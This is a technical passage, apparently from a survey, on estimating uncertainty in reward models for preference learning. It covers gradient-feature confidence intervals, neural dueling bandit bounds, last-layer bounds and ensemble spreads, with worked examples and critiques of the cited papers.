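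Ignoring $\lambda$, a standard error computed from $V$ is at most half the one computed from $H$, because $w_i$ is never more than 0.25. The resulting interval is therefore at most half as wide. In the example, $V$ is $\mathrm{diag}(100, 4)$, and the standard errors are 0.1 and 0.5 instead of 0.2 and 1.0. If all the gaps are close to zero, doubling the standard error from $V$ corrects it. Otherwise the right factor is between 2 and $1/\sqrt{\kappa}$, which is 7.5 for gaps up to 4 and 55 for gaps up to 8.

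No single factor works when gaps are larger in some directions than in others. Suppose the 100 comparisons about detail all had a gap of 4, so that about 98 of 100 people preferred the more detailed response. Each comparison's weight falls to 0.018, and the standard errors computed from $H$ are 0.75 for detail and 1.0 for formality, so the two reward weights are almost equally uncertain. $V$ is unchanged and still implies that detail is measured five times more precisely than formality. An algorithm that ranks pairs by $V$ would therefore send nearly all new labelling to formality, and an interval built from $V$ would be far too narrow for detail. Recomputing $H$ after the last refit takes only one pass over stored feature differences, so there is little reason to report intervals based on $V$.

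## Extending the interval to neural networks with gradient features

When training also changes a reward model's features, the previous section's intervals can still apply if the network is almost linear in its parameters. The gradient of the reward then replaces the feature vector.

### From features to gradients

Let $r_\theta(x,y)$ be the output of a network with parameters $\theta$, and let $\theta_0$ be the parameters before training. A first-order Taylor expansion gives

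$$r_\theta(x,y) \approx r_{\theta_0}(x,y) + \nabla r_{\theta_0}(x,y)^\top(\theta-\theta_0).$$

The gradient $\nabla r_{\theta_0}(x,y)$ lists the derivative of the reward with respect to each parameter. These derivatives are the gradient features of the response. For two responses to the same prompt, the change in the reward gap during training is approximately $g^\top(\theta-\theta_0)$, where

$$g = \nabla r_{\theta_0}(x,y_1) - \nabla r_{\theta_0}(x,y_2).$$

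The gap before training is a known number, so all the uncertainty is in this change. The gradient difference $g$ replaces $z$, both in $H$ and in the variance of the gap, which becomes $g^\top (H+\lambda I)^{-1} g$. If the reward is linear in fixed features, $g$ equals $z$ and the formula stays the same. In a large network, $g$ has far more entries than there are comparisons, so $H$ has no inverse and $\lambda$ is needed to make $H+\lambda I$ invertible. The $\lambda$ term now penalises distance from $\theta_0$ instead of from zero.

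A reward with two parameters shows how the linear approximation can fail. Let $r = a \cdot b \cdot s$, where $s$ measures how detailed a response is, and start from $a=b=1$. At $s=1$, the reward is 1 and its gradient with respect to $(a, b)$ is (1, 1). Suppose training moves both parameters to 1.5. The linear approximation predicts a reward of 2, but the actual reward is 2.25. The gradient has also grown to (1.5, 1.5), so the features are 50% larger than when training began.

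A larger model combines $m$ such products into $r = \frac{1}{\sqrt m}\sum_j a_j b_j s$, with starting weights whose mean square is 1. The smallest parameter change that would raise the reward by 1 under the linear approximation is spread over $2m$ parameters, so each moves by about $1/(2\sqrt m)$. The error of the approximation is at most $0.25/\sqrt m$, and the features change by $0.5/\sqrt m$ of their length. With 10,000 products, the error is at most 0.0025 and the features change by 0.5%.

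The neural tangent kernel is the inner product of two responses' gradients, and it measures how much a training step on one response changes the reward of the other. In very wide networks, the parameters barely move during training, so the kernel stays almost constant. This is called the neural tangent kernel regime. Jacot and colleagues proved that the kernel stays constant in the limit of infinite width.

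### How close fine-tuning is to linear

Fine-tuning starts from a capable model and may not move it far, which makes the approximation more plausible. *Linearization Explains Fine-Tuning in Large Language Models* (Rahimi Afzal, Esmaeilbeig and colleagues, 2026) reports that Malladi and colleagues proved that some kinds of fine-tuning follow the kernel under certain conditions, but also found cases in their experiments that did not.

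Rahimi Afzal and colleagues measured the difference between a fine-tuned model's predictions and those of its linear approximation. They fine-tuned RoBERTa-base, a language model with 125 million parameters, to judge grammar (the CoLA dataset) and sentiment (SST-2). They used LoRA, which freezes the original weights and trains a small correction, expressed as the product of two thin matrices. A penalty of strength $\lambda$ kept the parameters near their starting values.

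| Dataset | Penalty $\lambda$ | Distance between outputs | KL divergence between predictions | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CoLA | 0 | 1.47 | 0.21 | 79.7% |
| CoLA | 10 | 1.12 | 0.14 | 79.6% |
| CoLA | 50 | 1.06 | 0.11 | 74.6% |
| SST-2 | 0 | 2.79 | 0.54 | 91.6% |
| SST-2 | 10 | 2.30 | 0.43 | 91.2% |
| SST-2 | 50 | 1.71 | 0.32 | 89.3% |

A penalty of 10 brought the outputs 17% to 24% closer with almost no loss of accuracy. Weaker penalties did not reliably help. On SST-2, a penalty of 0.1 raised the distance to 3.40. The remaining differences are large. For scale, the KL divergence between a 93% prediction and a 50% prediction is 0.43 nats. These models are small classifiers, so the figures may not apply to reward models, but they give little reason to assume without checking that a fine-tuned network is close to linear.

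LoRA raises a further difficulty because its correction is a product of two matrices, like $ab$ in the example, and developers usually start one of them at zero. The gradient with respect to the other matrix is then zero at the start and becomes non-zero during training. Gradients at $\theta_0$ therefore miss a whole group of features that the trained model uses.

### The neural dueling bandit bound

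A dueling bandit is a learner that repeatedly picks two options, sees which one a person prefers, and tries to find the best option. Verma, Dai and colleagues (2024), in *Neural Dueling Bandits*, prove a bound on reward gaps for a learner that fits a neural network to these choices. Write $\tilde g = g/\sqrt m$ for the gradient difference scaled by the network's width $m$. With probability at least $1-\delta$, over $T$ rounds,

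$$\big|\text{estimated gap} - \text{true gap}\big| \;\le\; \nu\,\sqrt{\tilde g^\top V^{-1}\tilde g} \;+\; 2\varepsilon,$$

$$V = \sum_i \tilde g_i\tilde g_i^\top + \frac{\lambda}{\kappa}I, \qquad \nu = \frac{1}{\kappa}\sqrt{\tilde d + 2\log(1/\delta)} + B\sqrt{\frac{\lambda}{\kappa}} + 1.$$

Verma and colleagues divide the constants differently between the multiplier and the norm, but the product is the same.

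| Term | Definition |
|---|---|
| $V$ | Unweighted sum of outer products of gradient differences for the pairs already compared, plus a multiple of the identity |
| $\kappa$ | Smallest slope of the sigmoid over the possible reward gaps, as before |
| $\tilde d$ | Effective dimension, $\log\det\big(I + \tfrac{\kappa}{\lambda}\sum \tilde g\tilde g^\top\big)$, summed over every pair the learner could have compared |
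| $B$ | Upper limit on the complexity of the true reward, measured with the neural tangent kernel |
| $\varepsilon$ | Limit on the error of the linear approximation, $C\,m^{-1/6}\sqrt{\log m}\;L^3(T/\lambda)^{4/3}$, for a network with $L$ layers and an unspecified constant $C$ |

The bound holds at once for all the pairs available in each round and for all rounds, even if the learner chooses pairs using earlier answers. It is therefore comparable to the strongest guarantee in the previous section. It requires these conditions:

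- The network is fully connected, with ReLU activations and the same width in every hidden layer.
- Its parameters exactly minimise the log-loss plus a penalty on distance from $\theta_0$, and $\lambda$ is larger than $\kappa$.
- True rewards lie between −1 and 1, and people choose according to the Bradley–Terry model.
- The matrix of kernel values between all the responses has a smallest eigenvalue above zero.
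- Each input vector has length 1 and two identical halves. With a matching choice of $\theta_0$, this makes every output zero before training.
- The width exceeds a polynomial in $T$, $L$, $1/\kappa$, $1/\lambda$ and the inverse of that smallest eigenvalue.

As written, the eigenvalue condition fails if the same response appears in two rounds, because the kernel matrix then has two identical rows. This happens when a ranking is split into pairs that share responses. Counting each distinct response once would probably fix the problem.

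The proof first shows that a sufficiently wide network has enough gradient features for some parameter vector to reproduce the true reward exactly on all the responses involved. It then shows that training stays near $\theta_0$. Before training, every predicted gap is zero, so each of the $T$ comparisons contributes $\log 2$ to the loss before it is divided by $m$. Training does not increase the sum of the loss and the penalty $\tfrac{\lambda}{2}\|\theta-\theta_0\|^2$, so the penalty is at most $T\log 2/m$ and the parameters move by less than $2\sqrt{T/(m\lambda)}$. Within that distance, the network's output stays within $\varepsilon$ of its linear approximation. The rest of the proof follows the argument for fixed features, using a confidence ellipsoid for logistic regression and then the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality.

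To compute the multiplier for the example with detail and formality, we treat the two features as gradients. We assume 100 comparisons on detail, 4 on formality, gaps of at most 2 and $\lambda/\kappa$ just above 1. Then $1/\kappa$ is 9.5, $\tilde d$ is $\log 101 + \log 5$, or 6.2, and $B$ is 2. The multiplier is about 36, which gives margins of ±3.6 for detail and ±16 for formality. Both margins are wider than the assumed range of −2 to 2, even without the remainder $2\varepsilon$.

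The remainder is a bigger problem. Doubling the number of comparisons multiplies it by 2.5, so for a network of fixed width, more data eventually loosens the bound. Keeping the remainder constant after each doubling would require a network about 256 times as wide. *Neural Variance-aware Dueling Bandits with Deep Representation and Shallow Exploration* (Oh, Park and Paik, 2025) points out that the full conditions require a width of order $T^{14}$, which for $T = 1{,}000$ comparisons is $10^{42}$, ignoring constants. The paper reduces the requirement to order $T^6$ for a method that uses only last-layer features, but that is still $10^{18}$, compared with GPT-3's width of 12,288.

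Verma and colleagues tested networks of width 50. They set the multiplier to 1.0, the value that worked best for a linear baseline, so the $\delta$ of 0.05 had no effect on the width of the intervals. They took gradients at the trained parameters and penalised distance from zero instead of from $\theta_0$. One of their two test rewards averages about 5.6, although the theorem assumes rewards of at most 1. The algorithms found good options faster than linear methods did, but Verma and colleagues measured only the quality of the choices, not how often the intervals contained the true gap.

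### Using the language model as the reward model

Lin, Verma and colleagues (2025), in *ActiveDPO*, apply this bound to a language model trained by direct preference optimisation, or DPO. DPO trains the policy on comparisons without a separate reward model. Rearranging the formula for $\pi^*$ gives a reward of $\beta\log(\pi_\theta/\pi_{\text{ref}})$ plus a prompt constant, so the policy's own probabilities define a reward for every response. The gradient difference is then

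$$g = \beta\big[\nabla\log\pi_\theta(y_1\mid x) - \nabla\log\pi_\theta(y_2\mid x)\big].$$

Like the bound above, their first proposition bounds the error in a gap by a multiplier times the norm of the gradient difference under $V^{-1}$, plus a remainder. However, it uses gradients at the current parameters in both $g$ and $V$. This suits practice because these gradients describe the model that people will use.

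To justify the substitution, the proof bounds how far the gradients move during training. In a network of width $m$, they have length of order $\sqrt m$ and move by at most order $m^{1/3}$, ignoring logarithms, so their relative change is at most of order $m^{-1/6}$. Reducing this bound tenfold requires a network a million times wider. The resulting change in the norm adds a term to the remainder proportional to $\lambda^{-5/6}\,T^{4/3}m^{-1/6}\sqrt{\log m}\,L^{9/2}$. Combining the two steps should multiply that term by $\nu$, but the printed statement omits this factor.

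DPO meets one of the conditions without the duplicated inputs, because the policy starts as a copy of $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ and every implied reward gap is therefore zero before training. The other conditions are harder to satisfy. Lin and colleagues acknowledge that the theory concerns fully connected networks and that there is no general proof of a key step for transformers, namely that the trained network's predictions converge to those of a Gaussian process (the distribution over functions that the kernel defines). They cite a proof that the kernel stays constant in very wide transformers, but this does not establish that a transformer of ordinary width behaves the same way.

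They also train with the standard DPO loss, which has no penalty on distance from $\theta_0$. The argument that the parameters stay close to $\theta_0$ depends on that penalty. Without it, $\lambda$ in the matrix does not correspond to anything in the training procedure.

### The last-layer bound

A method that requires less computation uses gradients for the final layer only. These gradients are the last-layer features $\phi(x,y)$ from the previous section, here called the response's embedding $e(x,y)$. The model already computes the embedding when it scores the response, so the method needs no backward pass.

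Zhang, Ton and colleagues (2024), in *Overcoming Reward Overoptimization via Adversarial Policy Optimization with Lightweight Uncertainty Estimation*, use this method in AdvPO, which trains a policy against pessimistic rewards. For an infinitely wide network with a positive definite kernel matrix, they state that with probability at least $1-\delta$,

$$|r^*(x,y)-\hat r(x,y)| \le b\sqrt{e(x,y)^\top M^{-1}e(x,y)} + \text{const}, \qquad M = \lambda I + \sum_i\big(e_i^+e_i^{+\top} + e_i^-e_i^{-\top}\big).$$

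Here $r^*$ is the true reward, $e_i^+$ and $e_i^-$ are the embeddings of the chosen and rejected responses in comparison $i$, and $b$ depends on the data and $\delta$. Once $M^{-1}$ is available, each new response takes about $d^2$ operations, where $d$ is the embedding length. For $d = 4{,}096$, that is about 17 million multiplications, a tiny fraction of what the model needs to process one word.

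The additive constant covers errors in the layers below the last one. The derivation bounds these errors but gives no number. Zhang and colleagues drop the constant when comparing responses because it is the same for all of them. This is correct for the bound, but the actual errors can differ between responses. Suppose the lower layers give nearly the same embedding to a correct proof and to one with a subtle mistake. The last-layer method then estimates a reward gap close to zero with almost no uncertainty. Gradients for all layers could still differ between the two proofs.

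The matrix $M$ raises a separate problem because it adds up individual responses, while people choose between pairs. For any two embeddings,

$$e_1e_1^\top + e_2e_2^\top = \tfrac12\,(e_1-e_2)(e_1-e_2)^\top + \tfrac12\,(e_1+e_2)(e_1+e_2)^\top.$$

The first term on the right describes what the choice can measure, and the second describes what the two responses have in common, which the choice provides no information about. $M$ weights both terms equally.

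Suppose every comparison is between responses with embeddings (3, 2) and (2, 2), where the numbers are again detail and formality. The responses are equally formal, so no choice reveals anything about the weight on formality. With $\lambda = 1$ and no multiplier, the widths for a new pair that differs by one unit are:

| Comparisons | Matrix | Differs in detail | Differs in formality |
|---|---|---|---|
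| 100 | Sum over responses ($M$) | 0.14 | 0.18 |
| 100 | Sum over differences | 0.10 | 1.0 |
| 10,000 | Sum over responses ($M$) | 0.014 | 0.018 |
| 10,000 | Sum over differences | 0.010 | 1.0 |

With $M$, the uncertainty about formality shrinks as irrelevant comparisons accumulate, whereas with the matrix of differences it stays at the value set by $\lambda$. The identity above implies that, for the same $\lambda$, the width from differences is at least 0.71 times the width from $M$ and can be many times larger, so $M$ can make a gap look far more certain than it is.

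This also affects the proof, which takes its confidence region from a theorem about outcomes of single options. In that theorem, each outcome provides information along the option's own features. The Bradley–Terry likelihood has curvature only along feature differences, so the theorem doesn't apply, and the stated bound cannot hold in general. The bound would also cover the reward of a single response, but comparisons don't determine that reward's level. The previous section's interval avoids both problems because it uses feature differences throughout.

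Oh and colleagues also build their matrix from differences, and they include a bias term for features that change between rounds. But the variance-aware version of their method divides each outer product by the estimated variance of the choice, $p(1-p)$, whereas $H$ multiplies by it. At a gap of 4, a comparison has a weight of up to 57 instead of 0.018. Their theorem compensates with a large multiplier, and using the matrix without it would give intervals that are far too narrow where choices are nearly certain.

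### Computing the width for a large model

Using gradients from more than the last layer requires compression. Lin and colleagues apply the method to models with 2 to 7 billion parameters.

They first restrict the gradient to LoRA parameters, which they say make up 1% to 2% of the full model. Even then, each response to a model with 7 billion parameters has a gradient of 70 to 140 million numbers, and $V$ would have at least 5 quadrillion entries.

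They then multiply each gradient by a random matrix that reduces it to 8,192 numbers. $V$ now has 67 million entries, or 537 megabytes in double precision. The projection works because the width depends only on inner products between gradients, as an identity shows. If the rows of $G$ are the training gradient differences, $K = GG^\top$ and $k = Gg$, then

$$g^\top(G^\top G+\lambda I)^{-1}g = \frac1\lambda\Big[g^\top g - k^\top(K+\lambda I)^{-1}k\Big].$$

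By the Johnson–Lindenstrauss lemma, a random projection approximately preserves inner products. For unit vectors projected to 8,192 dimensions, the typical error is about 0.01. The identity divides this error by $\lambda$, so a small $\lambda$ requires a more accurate projection. The identity also requires less computation when there are few comparisons, since $K$ is only 500 by 500 for 500 comparisons. Multiplying each row of $G$ by $\sqrt{w_i}$ first applies the proper weights.

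To choose pairs for labelling, the algorithm repeatedly takes the candidate with the largest width and adds its outer product to $V$. Adding a pair reduces its squared width from $v$ to $v/(1+v)$, so 4 becomes 0.8. Near-duplicates of the pair also become less uncertain, which keeps the batch varied. The update needs no label, because $V$ depends only on which pairs people compare. *Linear and Neural Dueling Bandits with Delayed Feedback* (Wang, Lu and colleagues, 2026) uses the same property to update $V$ before labels arrive. But this counts comparisons that have no answers yet, so a reported interval should use only the labelled ones.

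Most of the computing time goes into the forward and backward passes that produce the gradients. In each round of the DPO experiments, the algorithm selected 50 pairs from 3,000 candidates, built from three responses to each of 1,000 prompts.

### Normalisation and response length

Lin and colleagues also rescale all gradients to length 1 before computing the width. This rescaling is not part of the bound, and it changes the result considerably. To see the effect, we can compare two pairs using the earlier matrix $H=\mathrm{diag}(25,1)$, which we keep fixed for simplicity.

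| Gradients of the two responses | Width of the gap | Width after normalising each gradient |
|---|---|---|
| (3, 0) and (1, 0) | 0.40 | 0 |
| (0.01, 0) and (0, 0.01) | 0.010 | 1.02 |

Normalising each gradient reverses the order of the two pairs. In the first pair the gradients point the same way, so normalising makes them identical and the uncertainty disappears. In the second pair any plausible change in the parameters would barely affect the gap, but normalising magnifies the difference between the gradients a hundredfold. Normalising the difference instead would also lose information, because a pair that differs by two units of detail would get the same width as one that differs by one unit.

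The paper justifies normalisation by response length, but it contradicts itself about the effect of length. When introducing the method, it says that longer responses produce smaller gradients, so the algorithm would favour short responses without normalisation. When discussing the experiments, it says that longer responses produce larger gradients, so the algorithm would favour long ones.

Either account can be true, depending on whether the code sums or averages over tokens, the word fragments that the model processes. The log-probability of a response is a sum over its tokens. If token gradients are roughly independent, a response four times as long has a gradient twice as large under a sum and half as large under an average. The DPO reward uses the sum, so its formula better fits the second account, in which longer responses have larger gradients. Normalisation improved the selected data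 on a question-answering task and made little difference on a summarisation task, but neither result shows the direction of the bias. Plotting gradient size against response length would show it.

If the reward is a sum over tokens, a larger gradient for a longer response may reflect real uncertainty, because more terms can be wrong. Removing this length effect may help select a useful training batch, but the normalised width no longer measures the error in the reward gap.

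### Ranking or interval

Ranking pairs by uncertainty requires much less than constructing an interval. The multiplier is the same for every pair, so it doesn't affect the order. The ranking only requires that pairs with larger widths tend to have larger errors.

Zhang and colleagues trained a policy against a 7-billion-parameter reward model, treating a 13-billion-parameter gold reward model as the truth and taking samples every ten steps. On both datasets, the last-layer width rose as the learned and gold rewards moved apart, so the width can be used to detect when a policy is moving toward responses that the reward model scores unreliably. The result is weaker evidence about individual responses, because any quantity that grew steadily during training would show a similar correlation.

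Even the ranking of pairs by uncertainty depends on $\lambda$. A LoRA gradient may have 70 million entries, but 62,000 comparisons can measure at most 62,000 directions. Suppose pair A lies within the measured directions and its gap has variance 0.2, while pair B has a small component outside them with squared length 0.1. This component adds $0.1/\lambda$ to B's variance. With $\lambda=1$ it adds 0.1, so B looks more certain than A if nothing else contributes. With $\lambda=0.01$ it adds 10, and B looks far less certain. Recomputing the ranking with $\lambda$ ten times larger and ten times smaller takes little compute and shows how much the ranking depends on it.

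An interval also needs the right scale, and none of these methods supplies one. Zhang and colleagues tune $b^2$, trying 1, 5, 10 and 15 and choosing the value that keeps uncertainty stable in later training and gives the highest reward on validation prompts. This selects a useful degree of caution but has no fixed relation to 95% coverage. The formulas also differ between papers. Wang and colleagues multiply by $\kappa/\lambda$, where Verma and colleagues use its square root. With $\lambda=1$ and gaps of up to 2, Wang and colleagues' interval is about a third as wide.

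For a first attempt at an interval, I would use the gradient version of the Bayesian linear head:

$$\text{estimated gap} \pm 1.96\sqrt{g^\top(H+\lambda I)^{-1}g}.$$

The gradients should come from the trained model and should not be rescaled. $H$ should include the weights $w_i$, and training should use the same penalty $\lambda$ on distance from $\theta_0$, on the scale of the summed loss. The factor 1.96 then gives the usual 95% interval if the network is close to linear over the range of plausible parameters and the prior is reasonable. No theorem guarantees this for a fine-tuned transformer. Until a test on held-out comparisons supports the 95% figure, the interval's width should be used only as a score for ranking uncertainty.

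## Estimating uncertainty from ensembles and other sampled models

Developers can train an ensemble of reward models, any of which could have resulted from the same comparisons, and use the disagreement between them to estimate uncertainty. This avoids the matrix calculations of the previous two sections, works for any network, and needs no linear approximation. Its accuracy depends on whether the models differ from each other in the same ways that they differ from the true reward.

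### Building an ensemble and reading its gaps

Train $K$ reward models, called members, and change something random each time, such as the initial weights or the sample of comparisons. For a new pair, let $\Delta_k$ be the reward gap that member $k$ gives. The ensemble's estimate and its spread are

$$\bar\Delta = \frac1K\sum_{k=1}^K \Delta_k, \qquad s = \sqrt{\frac{1}{K-1}\sum_{k=1}^K(\Delta_k-\bar\Delta)^2}.$$

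If five ensemble members give reward gaps of 0.9, 1.4, 1.1, 2.0 and 0.6, the mean gap $\bar\Delta$ is 1.2 and the sample standard deviation $s$ is 0.53. An interval for the gap has the form $\bar\Delta \pm c\,s$, where $c$ is a multiplier. *ActiveUltraFeedback* (2026), a method for choosing which comparisons to collect, builds bounds on single rewards in the same way and treats $c$ as a setting to tune.

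Dividing $s$ by $\sqrt K$, as one would for the standard error of an average, is a mistake. The result would shrink towards zero as we trained more members, even though they add no human judgements.

### Removing the offsets between members

Constant offsets between members' scores can look like disagreement (see the first section). Suppose one member scores two responses 5 and 3, and another scores them 1 and −1. Both give a gap of 2, so the gap has a standard deviation of 0, but each response's scores have a standard deviation of 2.8. Treating the two responses' errors as independent would give the gap a standard deviation of 4.

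Computing the score gap between two responses within each ensemble member, before comparing members, removes the problem. For a single response, subtracting the starting-model baseline from each member's score also removes it.

*RewardUQ* instead adds a centring term to the training loss of each member:

$$\frac{\gamma}{n}\sum_{i=1}^n\big(r(x_i,y_i^+)+r(x_i,y_i^-)\big)^2.$$

For the two members above, the sums are 8 and 0, so the term pulls the first member's scores down to (1, −1) without changing the gap between them. With more than two responses to a prompt, the term can also distort the gaps. Suppose A is 2 units better than B, B is 2 units better than C, and the data compare A with B and B with C. The term is zero only if A's score is the negative of B's and B's is the negative of C's, which would make A and C equal. A large $\gamma$ therefore shrinks real differences, whereas subtracting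 a baseline after training preserves them.

Some published methods do not centre each model's scores before measuring how much the models disagree. In *Uncertainty and Influence Aware Reward Model Refinement for Reinforcement Learning*, Sun, Guo and colleagues (2025) train an ensemble of LoRA adapters and select the half of the policy's responses whose uncentred scores vary most between adapters. Some of that variance may come from arbitrary offsets, because the adapters' scores have different distributions. The method accounts for these differences only later, when it converts each expert rating separately for every adapter.

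### The error from having few members

Most reward-model ensembles have three to ten members, too few to estimate a variance well. *A Unifying Lens on Reward Uncertainty in RLHF* (Hahami, Zimmermann and colleagues, 2026) gives the relative error of the variance estimate as $\sqrt{2/(K-1)}$ for $K$ members, or about 71% for five.

In the ideal case, the members' gaps and the true gap are independent draws from one normal distribution, and the correct multiplier for a 95% interval is $\sqrt{1+1/K}$ times the 97.5% point of Student's t distribution with $K-1$ degrees of freedom.

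| Members | Relative error of the variance | 95% range of $s$ if the true value is 1 | Coverage of $\bar\Delta \pm 1.96s$ | Multiplier for 95% coverage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 100% | 0.16 to 1.92 | 77% | 4.97 |
| 5 | 71% | 0.35 to 1.67 | 85% | 3.04 |
| 10 | 47% | 0.55 to 1.45 | 91% | 2.37 |
| 30 | 26% | 0.74 to 1.26 | 94% | 2.08 |
| 100 | 14% | 0.86 to 1.14 | 95% | 1.99 |

For the five gaps above, a multiplier of 1.96 gives an interval from 0.15 to 2.25, which excludes zero. The correct multiplier gives −0.4 to 2.8, which includes zero. A larger multiplier corrects the average coverage but not the ranking of pairs by uncertainty, because with five members, two equally uncertain pairs can easily have values of $s$ that differ by a factor of two.

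### When the spread approximates a posterior

Ideally, ensemble members behave like draws from a posterior distribution. When the reward is linear in fixed features, we know exactly how to produce such members.

Give each member random initial weights $\theta_k^0$, and add a penalty $\tfrac{\lambda}{2}\|\theta-\theta_k^0\|^2$ to its summed loss, so that it stays near its own starting point. Take a direction in which the information matrix $H$ has value $h$. If the log-likelihood is close to quadratic, training ends at

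$$\theta_k = \frac{h\,\hat\theta_k + \lambda\,\theta_k^0}{h+\lambda},$$

where $\hat\theta_k$ is the estimate from member $k$'s data alone. Now suppose the members have resampled data, so that $\hat\theta_k$ varies with variance $1/h$, and initial weights with variance $1/\lambda$. The variance of $\theta_k$ is then

$$\frac{h^2\cdot\frac1h+\lambda^2\cdot\frac1\lambda}{(h+\lambda)^2}=\frac{1}{h+\lambda},$$

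which is the variance from the Bayesian linear head. Leaving out either source of randomness makes the spread too small, as the earlier example with detail ($h=25$) and formality ($h=1$) shows for $\lambda=1$.

| What differs between members | Detail | Formality | A feature no comparison measured |
|---|---|---|---|
| Initial weights only | 0.04 | 0.50 | 1.00 |
| Resampled data only | 0.19 | 0.50 | 0 |
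| Both | 0.20 | 0.71 | 1.00 |
| Bayesian linear head | 0.20 | 0.71 | 1.00 |

Ensemble members that differ only in their initial weights all fit the same 100 noisy votes, so their spread understates the uncertainty about detail by a factor of five. If only the training data differ, the members give identical estimates for a feature that the data never measured, and their spread shows no uncertainty about it.

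*RewardUQ* penalises each head in its ensembles for moving away from its random initial weights, to keep the heads diverse. It divides the penalty by the number of parameters $d$ and averages the loss over $n$ comparisons. The initial weights would therefore need a variance of $d/(2n\lambda)$ to match the penalty, but standard initialisation schemes set the variance for other reasons.

Resampling must also add the right amount of randomness. The usual bootstrap draws $n$ comparisons with replacement. A simpler version gives each comparison a weight of 0 or 2 with equal probability, and these weights have the same mean and almost the same variance as the bootstrap's counts. Training each member on a random 90% of the data gives a spread a third as large as the bootstrap's. If the comparisons come from rankings, we should resample whole rankings instead of single pairs.

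None of this guarantees coverage. The derivation assumes that the likelihood is nearly quadratic, the features stay fixed and training reaches the minimum. With few comparisons per feature, the bootstrap also has the bias of high-dimensional logistic regression, and each ensemble member is trained on only some of the distinct comparisons.

### What the members still share

An exact identity shows how disagreement relates to error. If the true gap is $\Delta^*$, then

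$$\frac1K\sum_k(\Delta_k-\Delta^*)^2 = (\bar\Delta-\Delta^*)^2+\frac1K\sum_k(\Delta_k-\bar\Delta)^2.$$

The left side is the average squared error of a member, and the last term is the spread, which equals the error that averaging removes. The other term is the error of the average. An interval should describe this error, but we cannot calculate it from the members' gaps. The five gaps above have the same spread whether the true gap is 1.2 or −3. We have reason to expect the two terms to be similar in size if the members were trained on properly resampled data, but not if they differ only in their seeds.

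*Scaling Laws of Ensemble Uncertainty in Language Models* (Ravanbakhsh, Nitchi and Ngo, 2026) derives the same split for language models' prediction loss and calls the two parts visible and invisible. The invisible part includes every error that all ensemble members make, such as one caused by a network too small to represent the right answer.

Ways of building an ensemble differ mainly in how much the members have in common.

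| What varies | What all members share | Cost of $K$ members |
|---|---|---|
| Pretraining seed | Architecture, pretraining text, comparisons | $K$ pretraining runs and $K$ fine-tuning runs |
| Fine-tuning seed | Pretrained weights, comparisons | $K$ fine-tuning runs |
| Resampled comparisons | Pretrained weights, labellers' common habits | $K$ fine-tuning runs |
| Separate heads on a frozen model | All features below the heads | One pass through the model, then $K$ small heads |
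| LoRA adapters | Pretrained weights, comparisons | $K$ cheaper fine-tuning runs and $K$ passes per response |
| Dropout at prediction time | One set of trained weights | One training run, then $K$ passes through the layers after the dropout |

Ravanbakhsh and colleagues measured how much the spread between models shrinks when they share part of their training. Their small language models had a common first stage and then saw the remaining text in different orders. Compared with fully independent runs, the spread fell by a fraction of about $0.857\,f^{0.445}$, where $f$ is the shared fraction of training. Models that branched halfway lost 63% of the spread, and the formula predicts a loss of 82% if only the last tenth differs. Pairs of LoRA adapters that branched after 62.5% of training had a quarter to half the spread of full fine-tuning from the same point. Combined with the formula, this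 leaves the adapters with about 8% to 15% of the independent spread. This spread behaves like a variance, so the corresponding standard deviation would be 28% to 39% of the independent one.

Reward models in an ensemble usually share all of their pretraining, which suggests an even larger loss. However, reward fine-tuning adds a new output and a new objective, so the formula may not apply exactly. The direction is consistent with evidence from reward models: *Helping or Herding?* (Eisenstein, Nagpal and Agarwal, 2023) found that ensembles with different pretraining seeds generalised better than ensembles with different fine-tuning seeds.

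We might try to restore the lost variety by rewarding members for disagreeing. When Ravanbakhsh and colleagues added a disagreement term to the training objective, the spread between members grew at every model size, but the individual members became worse by nearly as much as the ensemble gained from averaging. In their character-level models, the spread also changed little with more training data after an initial phase. A standard error should keep falling as training data is added, so disagreement between seeds cannot be used as one without further checks.

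Dropout, which sets random features to zero, has a similar problem. Suppose we drop each feature of a linear head with probability $q$, rescale the rest, and use the same random choice for both responses. The variance of the gap is

$$\frac{q}{1-q}\sum_j\theta_j^2z_j^2.$$

The formula for the dropout standard deviation contains the fitted weights and the dropout rate, but not the number of comparisons. In the example, detail and formality both had a fitted weight of 0.4, with a standard error of 0.2 for detail and 1.0 for formality. A dropout rate of 10% gives both weights a standard deviation of 0.13.

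### An early test on reward models

In *Uncertainty Estimation for Language Reward Models*, Gleave and Irving (2022) tested whether an ensemble of fine-tuned reward models is more uncertain where it is wrong. They trained on 92,858 human comparisons between summaries of Reddit posts and tested on another 50,719, plus 2,284 comparisons of news summaries to check behaviour on a different kind of text. All members of an ensemble started from the same pretrained language model, which had 117 million, 417 million or 1.3 billion parameters. Each member had its own randomly initialised final layer and its own bootstrap weights of 0 or 2 on the training comparisons, and training adjusted the whole network.

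The ensemble's average probabilities were well calibrated. At each probability level, people chose the response about as often as the ensemble predicted, and the match improved with larger models and more data. But checking calibration evaluates only total uncertainty, not the epistemic part.

They then tried using the ensemble to reduce the number of labels needed. They collected 4,096 labels for a 417-million-parameter model, each time choosing one pair from 16 random candidates. One strategy chose the pair with the prediction closest to 50%. Another chose the pair on which the members' probabilities varied most. A third, Thompson sampling, picked a member at random and chose according to its highest predicted reward. Over five training seeds, none did significantly better than choosing pairs at random.

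To find out why, Gleave and Irving needed to know the true probabilities, so they trained a model on all the human data and treated its predictions as the truth. They then drew new labels from those predictions and trained ensembles on part of the relabeled data. For each pair, they compared the variance of the members' predictions with the actual error, measured as the KL divergence between the true and predicted probabilities. The rank correlation was 0.25 with three members and only 0.36 with 42. Bootstrapping made no significant difference.

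A correlation of 0.36 may be better than it sounds, because even perfect standard errors predict only the typical size of an error. For example, if errors are normal and their true standard deviations vary log-normally between pairs, with one standard deviation corresponding to a factor of 1.5, the correlation between the logarithms of the true variance and the squared error is only 0.34. The comparison is rough because Gleave and Irving used a slightly different measure, and they did not report the highest correlation achievable on their data. Their result shows that the spread was a poor guide to individual errors, but not how much better any estimate could have done.

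Gleave and Irving suspected that the ensemble members were too similar because they all came from one pretrained model. Later measurements of shared training history support that explanation. Gleave and Irving also acknowledged that summarisation is a narrow task, where random selection may be hard to beat.

Their models were small by current standards, and ensembles may improve with size. In Ravanbakhsh and colleagues' fits, making a language model ten times larger reduces the spread by 17% to 37% and the invisible error by 32% to 53%, so the spread makes up a larger share of the total as models grow. For larger models, the spread also predicted which contexts had high reducible loss better than the entropy of a single model's predictions did. The ensembles consisted mainly of separately pretrained models, so the improvement may not extend to ensembles whose members share one pretrained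 model to save compute.

### Sampling models from a subspace

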